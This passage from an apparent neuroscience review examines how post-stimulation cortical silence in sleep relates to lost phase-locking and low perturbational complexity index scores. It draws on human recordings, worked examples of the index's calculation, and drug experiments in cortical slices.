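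In *Intracortical mechanisms of single pulse electrical stimulation (SPES) evoked excitations and inhibitions*, Hajnal, Szabó and colleagues (2024) inserted electrodes with 24 contacts, 0.15 millimeters apart, into the cortex of seven patients with epilepsy and stimulated the surface nearby with 10-milliampere pulses. In one patient, they separated the spikes of 26 neurons. Firing rose in the first 50 milliseconds after a pulse, fell significantly below baseline between 55 and 200 milliseconds, and rose again between 205 and 500 milliseconds. The drop coincided with a large negative wave in the surrounding field.

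That sequence matches the one in the sleep recordings and supports using the slow rebound as a sign of reduced firing. But the patients were awake, the electrodes lay inside or very close to the zone where seizures began, and the single-cell result comes from one person. The study shows that a strong pulse can briefly suppress firing in human cortex, but not that the suppression is deeper in sleep or that it ends phase-locking.

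### How much depends on the kind of pulse

If strong electrical pulses can suppress firing in an awake brain, the contrast between sleep and wakefulness might depend on the method of stimulation. In *Transcranial magnetic vs intracranial electric stimulation*, Comolatti, Hassan and colleagues (2025) compared magnetic and electrical pulses, using scalp EEG for both. They had waking data from 22 healthy people who received magnetic pulses and 31 patients with epilepsy who received electrical pulses through depth electrodes. They also had data from N3 sleep for 12 of the healthy people and 13 of the patients.

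In a simulation, the electrical pulse produced a peak field of 1,560 volts per meter in the cortex, compared with 120 for the magnetic pulse, but the electrical pulse's field covered a much smaller area. During wakefulness, electrical pulses suppressed high-frequency power in about 25% of the EEG channels, and magnetic pulses did so in fewer than 5%. During N3 sleep, both types of pulse suppressed it in more than a third of the channels.

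The magnetic results are easier to interpret than the electrical ones. A magnetic pulse caused almost no suppression during wakefulness but a great deal during sleep, so the suppression must reflect a change in the cortex. With electrical pulses, some of the suppression reflects the strength of the pulse. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that the effects of pulse strength and the state of the cortex add up, so that a strong, focused pulse recruits adaptation and inhibition even in wakefulness, while a weaker pulse is enough in sleep because these processes are easier to recruit.

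In sleep, average scores on a newer version of the perturbational complexity index fell from 59 to 21 with magnetic pulses and from 38 to 20 with electrical ones. The main contrast in the depth recordings therefore doesn't seem to be an artifact of electrical stimulation. The gap between 59 and 38 is harder to interpret, because the two groups differed in health and medication as well as in the type of pulse.

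### Activity that still spreads after 200 milliseconds

Some intracranial results fit the simple account less well. In *The neural tides of sleep and consciousness*, Usami, Korzeniewska and colleagues stimulated the frontal or parietal cortex of eight patients through electrodes on the brain's surface. They measured high-gamma activity (80–150 Hz), which roughly tracks the firing rate of nearby neurons. They estimated its spread by testing whether past activity at one site improved predictions of later activity at another.

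After frontal stimulation, more activity spread from the frontal to the parietal lobe in slow-wave sleep than in wakefulness. The difference appeared 245–280 milliseconds after the pulse, when phase-locking in the other study had already ended. There were no other significant differences between the two states after stimulation of either the frontal or the parietal lobe.

The conflict arises partly from the choice of sites. Usami and colleagues excluded sites where high-gamma activity fell immediately after the pulse, because a long suppression would have distorted the analysis. Those sites were the most likely to have entered an OFF period. Their earlier work had found that such decreases occur at sites strongly connected to the stimulated site and grow during sleep. The result therefore describes the parts of the network that did not fall silent immediately.

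High-gamma responses also tend to vary in phase from trial to trial. One area can raise the firing rate of another without fixing the timing of its activity, so more spread and less phase-locking can occur together. Even so, the greater spread is hard to reconcile with the claim that a pulse in slow-wave sleep has no effects on other areas after 200 milliseconds. It fits better with the narrower claim that precisely timed effects end early. The evidence for greater spread is thin because it comes from seven frontal stimulation sites in six patients and a single 35-millisecond window.

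### Sleepers with and without experiences

As described earlier, Nieminen and colleagues found a larger negative deflection and shorter alpha phase-locking just before people in NREM sleep reported no experience. The weight this finding deserves depends on details of the experiment.

The experimenters recruited 11 healthy people but could use data from only six. Two of the others could not sleep in the laboratory, and the rest had weak responses, saw flashes of light during stimulation, or showed brain responses to the sound of the coil. The experimenters questioned the six sleepers 244 times. They excluded cases in which the sleeper was unsure, confused or already awake, and seven with poor recordings, which left 187. In 39 of the 109 reports of an experience, the sleeper could not recall what it was.

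The pulses came about every two seconds, so the 30-second window before each awakening held at most 14 of them. Pooling the reports gave 1,187 pulses before reports of an experience and 923 before reports of no experience. The difference in the negative deflection was significant over both the front and the back of the scalp (P = 0.018 and 0.015), and separate analyses of stages 2 and 3 gave similar results.

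The evidence on phase-locking is weaker. Outside the alpha band, the median duration of phase-locking was almost the same before an experience as before none, at 62 and 59 milliseconds in the beta band and 59 and 57 in the gamma band. In the range of sleep spindles, 12–15 Hz, it was shorter before an experience (153 milliseconds) than before none (161). The alpha result had a P value of 0.028 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056, before any correction for testing four bands.

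The number of pulses could also have affected the measured durations. Nieminen and colleagues took phase-locking to end when the PLF first fell below the chance threshold, and that threshold is lower when there are more trials. It would be about 0.12 for the roughly 200 pulses per person before experiences and 0.14 for the roughly 150 before no experience. The PLF would then take slightly longer to reach the threshold before experiences, even if the responses were identical. A permutation test, which shuffles the trials between conditions, accounts for this if the shuffled groups keep their original sizes, but the measured 31-millisecond gap in the alpha band may still be a little too large.

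These durations also can't be compared with those from the depth electrodes. Pigorini and colleagues measured to the last significant point instead of the first drop, and used a much wider frequency band. A filter as narrow as the alpha band blurs timing over about a fifth of a second, so the alpha durations don't show exactly when the neurons' activity stopped depending on the pulse.

The control analysis, which used pulses given at least two minutes before awakening, supports the main comparison but not the result for dream length. The correlation between the deflection and report length fell only from 0.21 to 0.15. Only one of these correlations was significant, but they are too close to show that the relationship depended on the final 30 seconds before awakening.

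The experimenters raised the pulse strength for one participant after the fourth night because the responses had looked different from everyone else's. They reported only this participant's four later nights. The change was plausible, since a weak pulse may fail to trigger a slow wave, but with six participants, a choice made after seeing the responses could affect the results.

Lee, Baird and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed the same recordings in *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep*. They measured whether pairs of scalp channels kept a constant phase relative to each other, rather than relative to the pulse. In the 400 milliseconds after a pulse, channels were more synchronized at low frequencies, including the delta band (1–4 Hz), before reports of no experience, while some pairs were more synchronized in the alpha and beta bands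 before reports of an experience. In the delta band, parietal channels formed tighter clusters before reports of no experience in all six people. The network differences were not significant at 600–1,000 milliseconds.

One would expect this if a pulse drove much of the posterior cortex into the same slow wave when the sleeper was unconscious. But the sleepers and pulses were the same, so this isn't independent confirmation. Scalp channels also pick up overlapping signals, so one larger slow wave could make many of them appear more synchronized. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in the power of the response, or in statistical estimates of how much frontal and parietal activity influenced each other, but with only six people they could easily have missed a difference.

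Together, the two analyses show that the response to a pulse can vary with reported experience while a person remains in NREM sleep. They don't show that OFF periods cause the absence of experience. NREM sleep varies from minute to minute, and the response to a magnetic pulse depends on the slow waves that precede it. The parietal cortex may have been more deeply asleep before a "nothing" report, and the larger deflection may have been one sign of this. The experiment also didn't test the last step of the proposed explanation, the link to PCI, because 14 pulses per awakening are too few to calculate it.

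### The response in REM sleep

People in REM sleep are largely cut off from their surroundings but usually dreaming. Nieminen and colleagues summarize earlier work in which magnetic pulses during REM sleep evoked a complex response with recurrent, phase-locked waves, as they do in wakefulness. Sleep as such therefore does not shorten the response. The single slow wave is associated with non-REM sleep, and with the usual absence of vivid experience early in the night.

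Results from electrical stimulation are more mixed. *Phasic REM Transiently Approaches Wakefulness in the Human Cortex* (2017) describes pulses given through electrodes on the brain's surface in seven patients with epilepsy. Activity at 100–200 Hz rose briefly after a pulse and then fell, and the fall was deeper in REM sleep than in wakefulness. Within REM sleep, the fall was shallower within two seconds of a burst of eye movements (phasic REM sleep) than in the quieter periods around it (tonic REM sleep). The shape of the averaged response did not differ significantly between phasic and tonic REM sleep.

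Some suppression evidently occurs in REM sleep, at least after electrical pulses, which can also suppress activity in wakefulness. A partial drop in firing may leave enough active cells to keep the response going. An intermediate level of suppression would also fit REM sleep's mix of high acetylcholine and low norepinephrine. The 2017 experiment suggests that dreams might arise in the short bursts when the cortex comes closest to its waking state, but the patients gave no dream reports to check this against.

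REM sleep also changes where activity spreads. Usami and colleagues found that, 110–140 milliseconds after frontal stimulation, activity spread less within the frontal lobe in REM sleep than in wakefulness. After parietal stimulation, activity spread more within the parietal lobe in REM sleep than in light sleep, and the spread did not differ significantly from wakefulness. Only three patients received parietal stimulation, so the contrast between the lobes is tentative, but it suggests that a dreaming brain can respond less in one region while responding almost normally in another.

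These studies did not measure how long phase-locking lasts after an intracranial pulse in REM sleep. Pigorini and colleagues recorded only wakefulness and N3, and they named REM sleep as a priority for later work. On their account, phase-locking should continue well beyond 200 milliseconds in REM sleep, even at sites where high-frequency activity briefly drops. If it ended early during vivid dreaming, that would be evidence against the link between lost phase-locking and lost consciousness.

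## How the index turns an interrupted response into a low score

Phase-locking shows how long a pulse affects activity at one electrode, while the perturbational complexity index (PCI) describes the response of the whole cortex with a single number. Casali and colleagues (2013) designed PCI in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* to put both responses seen in sleep, the local one and the global slow wave, on the same scale as the waking response.

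### From a pulse to a grid of ones and zeros

The calculation starts with a 60-channel EEG recording of the responses to about 150 or more magnetic pulses at one site. The researchers align the responses to the pulse and average them, which largely cancels activity unrelated to the pulse.

Researchers then estimate which parts of the cortex produced the averaged voltages. The software assigns a current to each of about 3,000 points on the cortex, called sources. Sixty voltages aren't enough to determine 3,000 currents, so the software picks a solution that explains the voltages with as little total current as possible. Neighboring sources usually end up with similar currents, so the map is blurrier than it would be with 3,000 independent sources.

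The researchers then test whether the current at each source and moment is statistically significant. They repeatedly shuffle the data from before the pulse to find how strong an averaged current can get by chance, then mark any stronger current with a 1 and everything else with a 0. This produces a binary matrix with one row per source and one column per time point, covering roughly the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) used the interval from 8 to 300 milliseconds at 362.5 samples per second, which gives 106 columns and, with 3,000 sources, about 318,000 entries.

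Finally, the researchers sort the rows by how active each source was, because the order of the rows is arbitrary but affects how well the matrix compresses. *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks* (D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues, 2017) adapts the index for slices of cortex and describes sorting as a way to approximate the order with the lowest complexity.

### Counting patterns

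The compression step uses an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It goes through the matrix column by column and repeatedly cuts off the shortest piece that has not occurred before. The number of pieces, c, is small if most of the matrix repeats earlier parts.

The ideal measure would be the matrix's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could print it, but no algorithm can compute that length for every string. *Lempel-Ziv complexity reference* (Ruffini, 2017) describes a closely related Lempel-Ziv method as an estimate based on a very limited programming language, which can only copy earlier material and insert new symbols. The method therefore misses other kinds of regularity. For example, it scores the binary digits of π as almost random, although a short program can generate them.

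The index is the number of pieces, adjusted for the size of the matrix and the share of ones:

PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

Here L is the number of entries in the matrix (sources times time points), and H is the source entropy:

H = −p₁ log₂(p₁) − (1 − p₁) log₂(1 − p₁)

p₁ is the fraction of entries that are ones. H is 1 if half the entries are ones, 0.47 if a tenth are, and 0.08 if a hundredth are.

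In a very long random string, c approaches L · H / log₂(L). Dividing c by this quantity gives such a string a score of 1, whatever its length and share of ones. Without this normalization, a larger matrix would score higher because it has room for more patterns, and so would a matrix with a more even mix of ones and zeros. The normalization largely removes both effects, so the score depends mainly on how the ones are arranged.

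In healthy people, the score seems to depend little on where or how strongly the cortex is stimulated. Casali and colleagues tested five sites and fields from 80 to 160 volts per meter, and found no significant effect of site or strength on waking scores. In one sleeping person, a weaker pulse evoked a brief local response and a stronger one evoked a global slow wave, but the scores were similar, at 0.21 and 0.23. The same person scored 0.51 when awake.

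When there is hardly any response, H is close to zero, so dividing by it could turn a few stray 1s into a high score. Sinitsyn and colleagues therefore set the score to zero if H was 0.08 or less. At that level, about 1% of the entries are 1s, which is as many as their statistical test would be expected to produce by chance.

### Two small matrices

Suppose there are four channels and eight time points. In the synchronized matrix below, all the channels switch on together, stay on for four time points and then switch off. In the staggered matrix, each channel is also on for four time points, but the channels switch at different times.

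| Channel | Synchronized | Staggered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 |

To count the patterns, read down each column and join the columns into one string, as Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) did with spontaneous EEG. (The routine used for PCI handles the ends of columns a little differently, so its counts can differ slightly.)

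The synchronized matrix becomes sixteen ones followed by sixteen zeros. The first piece is a single 1. The algorithm can produce more ones by copying it, so the second piece runs through the other fifteen ones and ends at the first zero, which is new. The remaining fifteen zeros are copies of that zero and form the last piece, which counts even though it contains nothing new, so c = 3.

The staggered matrix becomes 1000 1100 0111 0010 1011 0100 1101 0011. The algorithm cuts this string into eight pieces:

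1 · 0 · 001 · 1000111 · 0010 · 1011 · 0100 · 11010011

Both matrices have L = 32, so log₂(L) = 5, and half of their entries are ones, so H = 1. The synchronized matrix scores 3 × 5/32 = 0.47, and the staggered one scores 8 × 5/32 = 1.25. A score can exceed 1 because the normalization is exact only for very long strings. Scores from such small matrices are too high to compare with those from real brains, but the two scores here differ only because the ones are arranged differently.

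The contrast is much greater at realistic size. If 3,000 sources switched on together for half of the 106 time points and then stopped, c would still be 3, and the score would be about 0.0002. Casali and colleagues measured an average of 0.24 in NREM sleep, so real sleeping responses are far from uniform. If a tenth of the entries were ones, a score of 0.24 would require about 2,000 pieces, compared with about 4,500 for the waking average of 0.55. Many of the sleeper's pieces may come from the edges of the slow wave, where sources cross the threshold at slightly different times.

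### Where an OFF period lowers the score

An OFF period can affect the calculation when the researchers average the trials and again when they compress the matrix.

Averaging across trials removes most activity that restarts at random times. With 150 trials, the 20-microvolt rhythm from the earlier phase-locking example would shrink to about 1.4 microvolts. Averaging shrinks the activity before the pulse in the same way, so the restarted rhythm looks like baseline and its entries are mostly zeros. The neurons may be as active as in wakefulness, but their activity adds almost nothing to the score.

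The restart has to be quite irregular for this to happen. A scatter of 25 milliseconds was enough to hide phase-locking at 10 Hz in 30 trials, but an average of 150 trials would still retain almost 6 microvolts of the rhythm. With a scatter of 40 milliseconds, the same average would retain less than 1 microvolt.

Casali and colleagues regard this filtering as an advantage because it removes muscle activity and other noise, along with brain activity that the pulse didn't cause. But it also removes effects that the pulse did cause if their timing varies, which may include the late spread of high-gamma activity that Usami and colleagues found in sleep. A low score therefore shows that the pulse had few complex effects with consistent timing, but not whether it had other effects.

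The compression step lowers the score when many sources do the same thing at the same time. The matrix records significant current rather than firing, and the slow wave that accompanies a silent period is a large current with consistent timing. After the stronger pulse in Casali and colleagues' sleeping subject, many regions showed steady significant current for a few hundred milliseconds. A shared OFF period can therefore appear as a series of columns filled mostly with ones, followed by columns of zeros once the averaged wave has faded. The algorithm can copy either kind of column from the one before.

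Because of the normalization, the score depends heavily on whether the repeated columns contain ones or zeros. A waking matrix might score 0.55, with ones in a tenth of its entries and patterns that are equally varied from start to finish. Replacing the second half with zeros roughly halves the number of pieces, but it also lowers H from 0.47 to 0.29, so the score falls only to about 0.45, still within the waking range. Replacing the second half with ones instead raises H to 0.99, and the score drops to about 0.13.

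This rough calculation suggests that ending a complex response early isn't enough to produce the scores seen in sleep. Either a uniform slow wave must fill part of the matrix, or the early response must already be simple. The global response to the stronger pulse fits the first description, and the local response to the weaker pulse fits the second, since it involved few sources and ended quickly. An explanation based on OFF periods therefore has to explain why the response is uniform as well as why it is short.

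### How the score builds up over time

PCI can also be calculated as a function of time since the pulse. D'Andola and colleagues give the formula:

PCI(t) = c(t) · log₂(L) / (L · H)

Here c(t) is the number of pieces found up to time t, and L and H still refer to the complete matrix. The curve ends at the ordinary PCI. It can level off but can't fall, because later activity never removes a piece the algorithm has already counted.

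The two small matrices show how this works. After each column, the number of pieces so far is:

| Columns read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Staggered | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The synchronized count rises once more when the channels switch off, then stops, however many silent columns follow. The staggered count keeps rising as long as the channels form new combinations.

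In a real response, PCI(t) should stop rising soon after phase-locking ends. The fast activity that might have created new combinations no longer has consistent timing, so it disappears from the average. The slow wave may continue with consistent timing, but it mostly adds columns that resemble earlier ones.

*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* measures when PCI(t) stops rising by rounding it to two decimal places and taking the first moment it reaches its maximum. In 20 healthy, awake people, that moment came on average 272 milliseconds after the pulse. The matrix ends at 300 milliseconds, so the method can't show how much longer a waking response might have kept adding patterns. In brain-injured patients with low scores, the rise stopped earlier, at a time that correlated with both the silence and the end of phase-locking.

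Part of the correlation between the index and phase-locking comes from how the two are measured. Both use the same recordings and require activity to have similar timing across trials, so noisy data could reduce both. The correlation with high-frequency suppression is more informative, because researchers measure power on each trial before averaging, and power doesn't depend on phase.

The timing in healthy people raises a further difficulty. Casali and colleagues found that PCI(t) rose at a similar rate in all states immediately after the pulse. At about 100 milliseconds, it leveled off in sleep and under anesthesia but kept growing in wakefulness. The curves moved apart fastest between 50 and 150 milliseconds. Yet in the eight healthy sleepers in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods*, high-frequency suppression did not begin until about 127 milliseconds on average, and phase-locking lasted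 until about 168.

Some of the difference between wakefulness and sleep may therefore arise before the OFF period is detectable. The order of events is uncertain because these numbers come from different groups of people and the method used to measure high-frequency power blurs timing by tens of milliseconds. But an early difference would fit the calculation above, where late silence alone was not enough to produce the low score. The sleeping cortex's first response is larger and slower than the waking cortex's, and may also be less varied.

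### A faster version of the index

*Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review, notes that calculating PCI requires at least 60 EEG channels, a model of the cortical sources and complex statistics, which could limit its use outside academic centers. PCIst (for "state transitions"), a 2019 version, works directly with the averaged signals at the electrodes. Destexhe and colleagues describe its use with electrodes inside the human brain and in rodents.

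PCIst starts with principal component analysis, which finds a small set of independent time courses that together reproduce most of the response. If all the channels do the same thing, one time course is enough. The method then measures how often each time course moves between clearly different levels. It compares the signal's values at every pair of time points, classifies each pair as "close" or "far apart", counts the changes between the two classes, and subtracts a weighted count from the period before the pulse. It chooses the cutoff for "close" that maximizes this difference. The score is the sum of the differences for all the time courses.

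Much of the reasoning about OFF periods also applies to PCIst. It too begins with an average over trials, which removes activity that restarts at random times. A slow wave shared by all the channels can be described with few time courses, each of which rises and falls only a few times. But PCIst doesn't measure compression. A perfectly regular rhythm has many transitions, so it could raise PCIst for as long as it lasted. A Lempel-Ziv algorithm, by contrast, could describe most of the rhythm as copies of the first cycle. This difference matters less for responses that last only a few hundred milliseconds, because they leave little time for regular repetition.

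PCIst can also detect small, fast waves that ride on top of a larger slow one. In the original index, such waves can disappear during the conversion to ones and zeros, because the slow wave keeps the signal above the threshold the whole time. If PCI were low only because slow waves were hiding complex fast activity in this way, PCIst should remain high in sleep. It doesn't: PCIst is the newer version whose scores fell sharply in sleep in the comparison of magnetic and electrical pulses described earlier. (It has its own scale, so those scores can't be compared with ordinary PCI scores.)

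The expert review reports a sensitivity of 91.9% for PCIst, slightly below that of the original index. It also reports that later patient studies got the best results in the 9–12 Hz band.

### Where the 0.31 cutoff comes from

Researchers usually treat a PCI above 0.31 as a sign that a person may be conscious. This threshold comes from observation, not from integrated information theory, which inspired the index. In the 2013 data, the highest of 42 scores from healthy people in NREM sleep or under midazolam, propofol or xenon was 0.31. The lowest of 110 waking scores was 0.44. Scores fell between these two values under lighter propofol sedation (0.34–0.42) and in one person just falling asleep (0.39).

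Casarotto and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, then looked for a cutoff in a larger benchmark group. According to Destexhe and colleagues, this group consisted of 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate, and the cutoff came from receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which compares the errors each possible cutoff would produce. The conscious conditions included wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anesthesia. A cutoff of 0.31 separated them from the unconscious conditions without error.

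A perfect result on the data used to choose a cutoff is weaker evidence than one on new data. Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to patients in a minimally conscious state, who show inconsistent but purposeful behavior, and it identified 94.7% of them. Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated this test in Moscow, with analysts who did not know the patients' diagnoses. Eleven of their 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cutoff of 0.31. This is close to the earlier result, but with so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%.

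Both tests measure how often the index detects consciousness in patients who show some sign of it. They can't establish how often it gives a high score to an unconscious person, because nobody can independently confirm that an unresponsive patient has no experiences.

The margin around the cutoff is also narrower than the 2013 data suggested. The waking scores of the 20 healthy people in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods* ranged from 0.32 to 0.64, so the lowest was barely above the cutoff. In clinical use, researchers stimulate several sites if possible and keep the highest score, so one poor recording is less likely to hide a complex response. Sinitsyn and colleagues could stimulate only one site in half of their patients, which they acknowledge may have made some scores too low.

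A low score is easier to misread than a high one. It can mean that the cortex fell silent after the pulse, but a weak pulse, a damaged stimulation site or a noisy recording can also lower the score. To attribute a low score to an OFF period, researchers need to check that the cortex responded strongly at first and that high-frequency activity then fell.

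## Changing the silence with drugs in slices of cortex

In the human sleep studies, experimenters could observe the silence after a pulse but not change it. In a slice of cortex, researchers can use drugs to weaken the neurons' tendency to fall silent while keeping the tissue, electrodes and pulse the same. If the silence lowers the score, the drugs should raise it.

D'Andola and colleagues tried this on 29 slices of ferret visual cortex, each 0.4 millimeters thick. The untreated slices produced a slow oscillation, with up states of about 0.3 seconds and silences that averaged 4.8 seconds. An array of 16 electrodes, half in the upper layers and half in the deep ones, covered about 3 by 0.9 millimeters. The researchers stimulated layer 5, where spontaneous up states usually begin, with 15 pulses per condition. They left about 10 seconds between pulses and varied the interval at random so that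 the slice would not synchronize with the stimulation. They chose a pulse strong enough to trigger a complete cycle of firing and silence in an untreated slice.

### A complexity score for 16 electrodes

The slice version of the perturbational complexity index (slice PCI) keeps the compression step and normalization of the human index, but it starts from firing instead of scalp voltage. D'Andola and colleagues estimated the firing rate near each electrode from power between 200 and 1,500 Hz, smoothed over 80 milliseconds. The electrodes were in the tissue, so they didn't need to estimate sources. An entry in the matrix is 1 if average firing at that electrode and moment is significantly above or below its level before the pulse.

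A silence can therefore count as part of the response, but only if the neurons were firing beforehand. Untreated slices were silent more than 90% of the time, so the silence after a pulse hardly differs from the baseline and adds mostly zeros. A drug that keeps the neurons firing makes later dips in firing detectable, and this alone could add patterns. Comparisons between treated and untreated slices have to allow for this effect.

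Slice scores are much lower than human scores and have no equivalent of the 0.31 cutoff. D'Andola and colleagues stress that slice scores have no relevance to consciousness.

In *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021) later tested the measure's reliability in nine slices. Pulses from 50 to 300 microamperes gave similar scores. The average score was slightly higher with 15 pulses (0.092) than with 60 (0.085). Using 15 pulses may inflate the scores a little, but the drug effects below are much larger.

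### Weakening the silence

In untreated slices, each pulse evoked an up state and then a long down state. Phase-locking lasted 0.25 seconds on average, about as long as the evoked up state, and slice PCI stopped rising at about the same time. The later the down state began at an electrode, the later phase-locking ended there. D'Andola and colleagues calculated this correlation after leaving out four outliers and 60 of the 464 channels, where pulses seldom evoked an up state. Its P value of about 10⁻⁷⁸ overstates the evidence because the 16 channels in a slice record much the same event.

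We also can't tell from the correlation whether phase-locking stays lost once firing returns, because the analysis ended two seconds after the pulse. If evoked silences were as long as spontaneous ones, the neurons in many trials had not resumed firing by then. The human depth recordings are better evidence on this point, because activity there recovered within half a second.

The researchers then added norepinephrine and carbachol, which activates acetylcholine receptors. Both reduce the potassium currents that follow firing. Irregular fluctuations at 2–3 Hz replaced the slow oscillation. A pulse now evoked a sharp response, a dip in firing that lasted less than a quarter of a second, and then repeated responses for up to two seconds. Slice PCI rose by about 80%.

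| Condition | Slices | Firing rate, relative to untreated up states | Slice PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow oscillation (no drugs) | 29 | 1 | 0.103 |
| Norepinephrine and carbachol | 14 | 1.48 | 0.184 |
| Kainate | 15 | 2.56 | 0.117 |

Phase-locking also lasted at least three times as long with norepinephrine and carbachol as in untreated slices. D'Andola and colleagues write that it was prolonged "by" 0.79 seconds, which would make it last just over a second. But 0.79 seconds may have been the total, since they found no significant difference from the 0.51 seconds they measured with kainate.

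The two drugs also raised the score in 21 slices from the prefrontal, motor and somatosensory cortex. When the researchers washed the drugs out of these slices, the scores returned to their earlier level, so it is unlikely that the rise came from the slices aging in the dish.

This is the intervention that the sleep studies lacked, and the result matched the hypothesis's prediction. But the drugs only shortened the silence, and the response kept its timing across the dip that remained. The length of a silence may therefore matter more than whether one occurs. The smoothed firing rate shows only slow fluctuations. By the formula given earlier, restart times would have to scatter by about 120 milliseconds to lower the phase-locking factor of a 2 Hz fluctuation to 0.3. A short dip leaves less time for that much variation than a silence of several seconds does.

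### The kainate control

Norepinephrine and carbachol also made the neurons fire more, and a more excitable network might give a more complex response for that reason alone. D'Andola and colleagues therefore tested kainate, which excites neurons through glutamate receptors but has little effect on potassium channels.

Kainate changed spontaneous activity much as the other two drugs did, but more strongly. It replaced the slow oscillation with irregular fluctuations at 2–3 Hz, and firing rose further. Approximate entropy, a measure of how irregular a signal is, increased by 71%, compared with 39% for norepinephrine and carbachol. Yet slice PCI, at 0.117, did not differ significantly from its untreated value and again stopped rising after about 0.25 seconds. The pulse evoked a sharp burst and a brief silence, after which firing resumed quickly but without the organized series of later responses.

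So in visual cortex, neither more firing nor more irregular spontaneous activity is enough to make the response complex. The baseline problem doesn't explain this result, because kainate kept the neurons firing before the pulse. The analysis could therefore detect dips as well as it could with the other drugs, and the score still stayed low. The kainate slices would have seemed the furthest from sleep if only their spontaneous activity had been recorded.

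The kainate results do not rule out a smaller role for excitability. In the 21 slices from other cortical areas, kainate raised the score significantly, though less than norepinephrine and carbachol did. D'Andola and colleagues suggest that a complex response requires a certain level of excitability, since a network that barely responds can't produce one, but that excitability alone is not sufficient. Within each condition, they found no relationship between a slice's firing rate and its score.

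The phase-locking result is harder to reconcile with their account. They write that kainate in visual cortex had "no effects on causality", but they measured a significant increase in the duration of phase-locking, from 0.25 to 0.51 seconds. The pulse affected the timing of activity for twice as long but the score hardly changed, so longer phase-locking doesn't guarantee a higher score. The later activity also has to differ from place to place and moment to moment, which fits the earlier calculation that an early end to the response can't produce a very low score by itself.

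### Blocking inhibition

Barbero-Castillo and colleagues, from the same Barcelona laboratory, used slice PCI to study inhibition. They started from two conditions: the slow oscillation and a state meant to be closer to wakefulness than norepinephrine and carbachol alone could produce. Slices treated with only those drugs still showed a synchronized rhythm at about 2.4 Hz, so the team also cooled the slices from 34 to 32 °C and lowered the calcium in the bath. This desynchronized the activity further, but the average score in 20 slices was 0.141, no higher than with the two drugs alone. The same slices scored 0.103 during the slow oscillation.

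They then blocked GABA-A receptors, which carry fast inhibition, with increasing doses of gabazine. In ten desynchronized slices, the score fell steadily as the dose rose, and at the highest dose it was below that of the untreated slow oscillation. Slow, synchronized activity returned, with large down states. Gabazine also lowered the score in nine slices that began in the slow oscillation. Another GABA-A blocker, bicuculline, had a similar effect, but the researchers relied on gabazine because bicuculline also blocks some calcium-activated potassium channels.

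Blocking the GABA-B receptors, which carry slow inhibition, lowered the score in 11 slices showing the slow oscillation, but the decrease in seven desynchronized slices was not significant. Destexhe and colleagues conclude that slow inhibition affects complexity only in the synchronized state. This is plausible because the interneurons that activate GABA-B receptors must fire intensely to do so, and they probably do that more often when the network is synchronized. But the score also tended to fall in the desynchronized slices (P = 0.072 at the highest dose), and seven slices are too few to exclude a moderate effect.

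The results from the slow oscillation show that a response can also lose complexity by becoming more synchronized and stereotyped, which happened when either fast or slow inhibition was blocked. Pulses in those slices already led to a down state, so blocking inhibition could not have lowered the score by introducing one. The length of the response cannot explain the change either. As in earlier slice experiments, blocking fast inhibition shortened the up states and blocking slow inhibition lengthened them, yet both lowered the score. Inhibition normally keeps some neurons quiet while others fire, and without it excitation recruits nearly all of them at once. In the extreme case, an epileptic discharge, neurons fire intensely but in a simple pattern.

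This second route partly overlaps with the first. Removing fast inhibition from desynchronized slices restored both down states and synchrony. *Inhibitory modulation of cortical up states* reports that progressively removing inhibition from slices in the slow oscillation also lengthens the down states. Neurons that fire more strongly should activate more potassium current, which was critical for the silence in Barbero-Castillo and colleagues' simulations. Synchronized firing and deep silence therefore probably reinforce each other.

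### Too little and too much inhibition in a model

Inhibition in a slice is easier to block than to strengthen in a controlled way, so Barbero-Castillo and colleagues used a simulation. They arranged 2,500 neurons, 80% of them pyramidal cells, in a square grid with local connections, and adapted the cell model of Compte and colleagues. The simulated slow oscillation scored 0.08. When they removed a potassium leak current to imitate the effect of acetylcholine and norepinephrine, the network desynchronized and scored 0.14. Both scores are close to those of real slices.

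Reducing fast inhibition by 20% during the slow oscillation lowered the score to 0.05, and waves of activity swept rapidly across the whole grid. With much stronger inhibition, activity broke up into local patches. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues conclude that complexity is greatest at an intermediate balance of excitation and inhibition, around the physiological level. Too little inhibition makes the neurons act together, and too much stops the effects of the pulse from spreading.

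The model supports the first half of this conclusion much better than the second. Increasing inhibition by 20% raised the score to 0.10. Increasing it by 90% gave 0.09 ± 0.02, which is not clearly lower and is still slightly above the starting value. A network with enough inhibition to block all spread would presumably score low, but these figures don't show where the decline begins. The small initial rise may itself depend on the silence, because with slightly more inhibition the neurons fired less during the up state, so they were less hyperpolarized afterwards and the down states were shorter.

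### Which currents, and how much cortex

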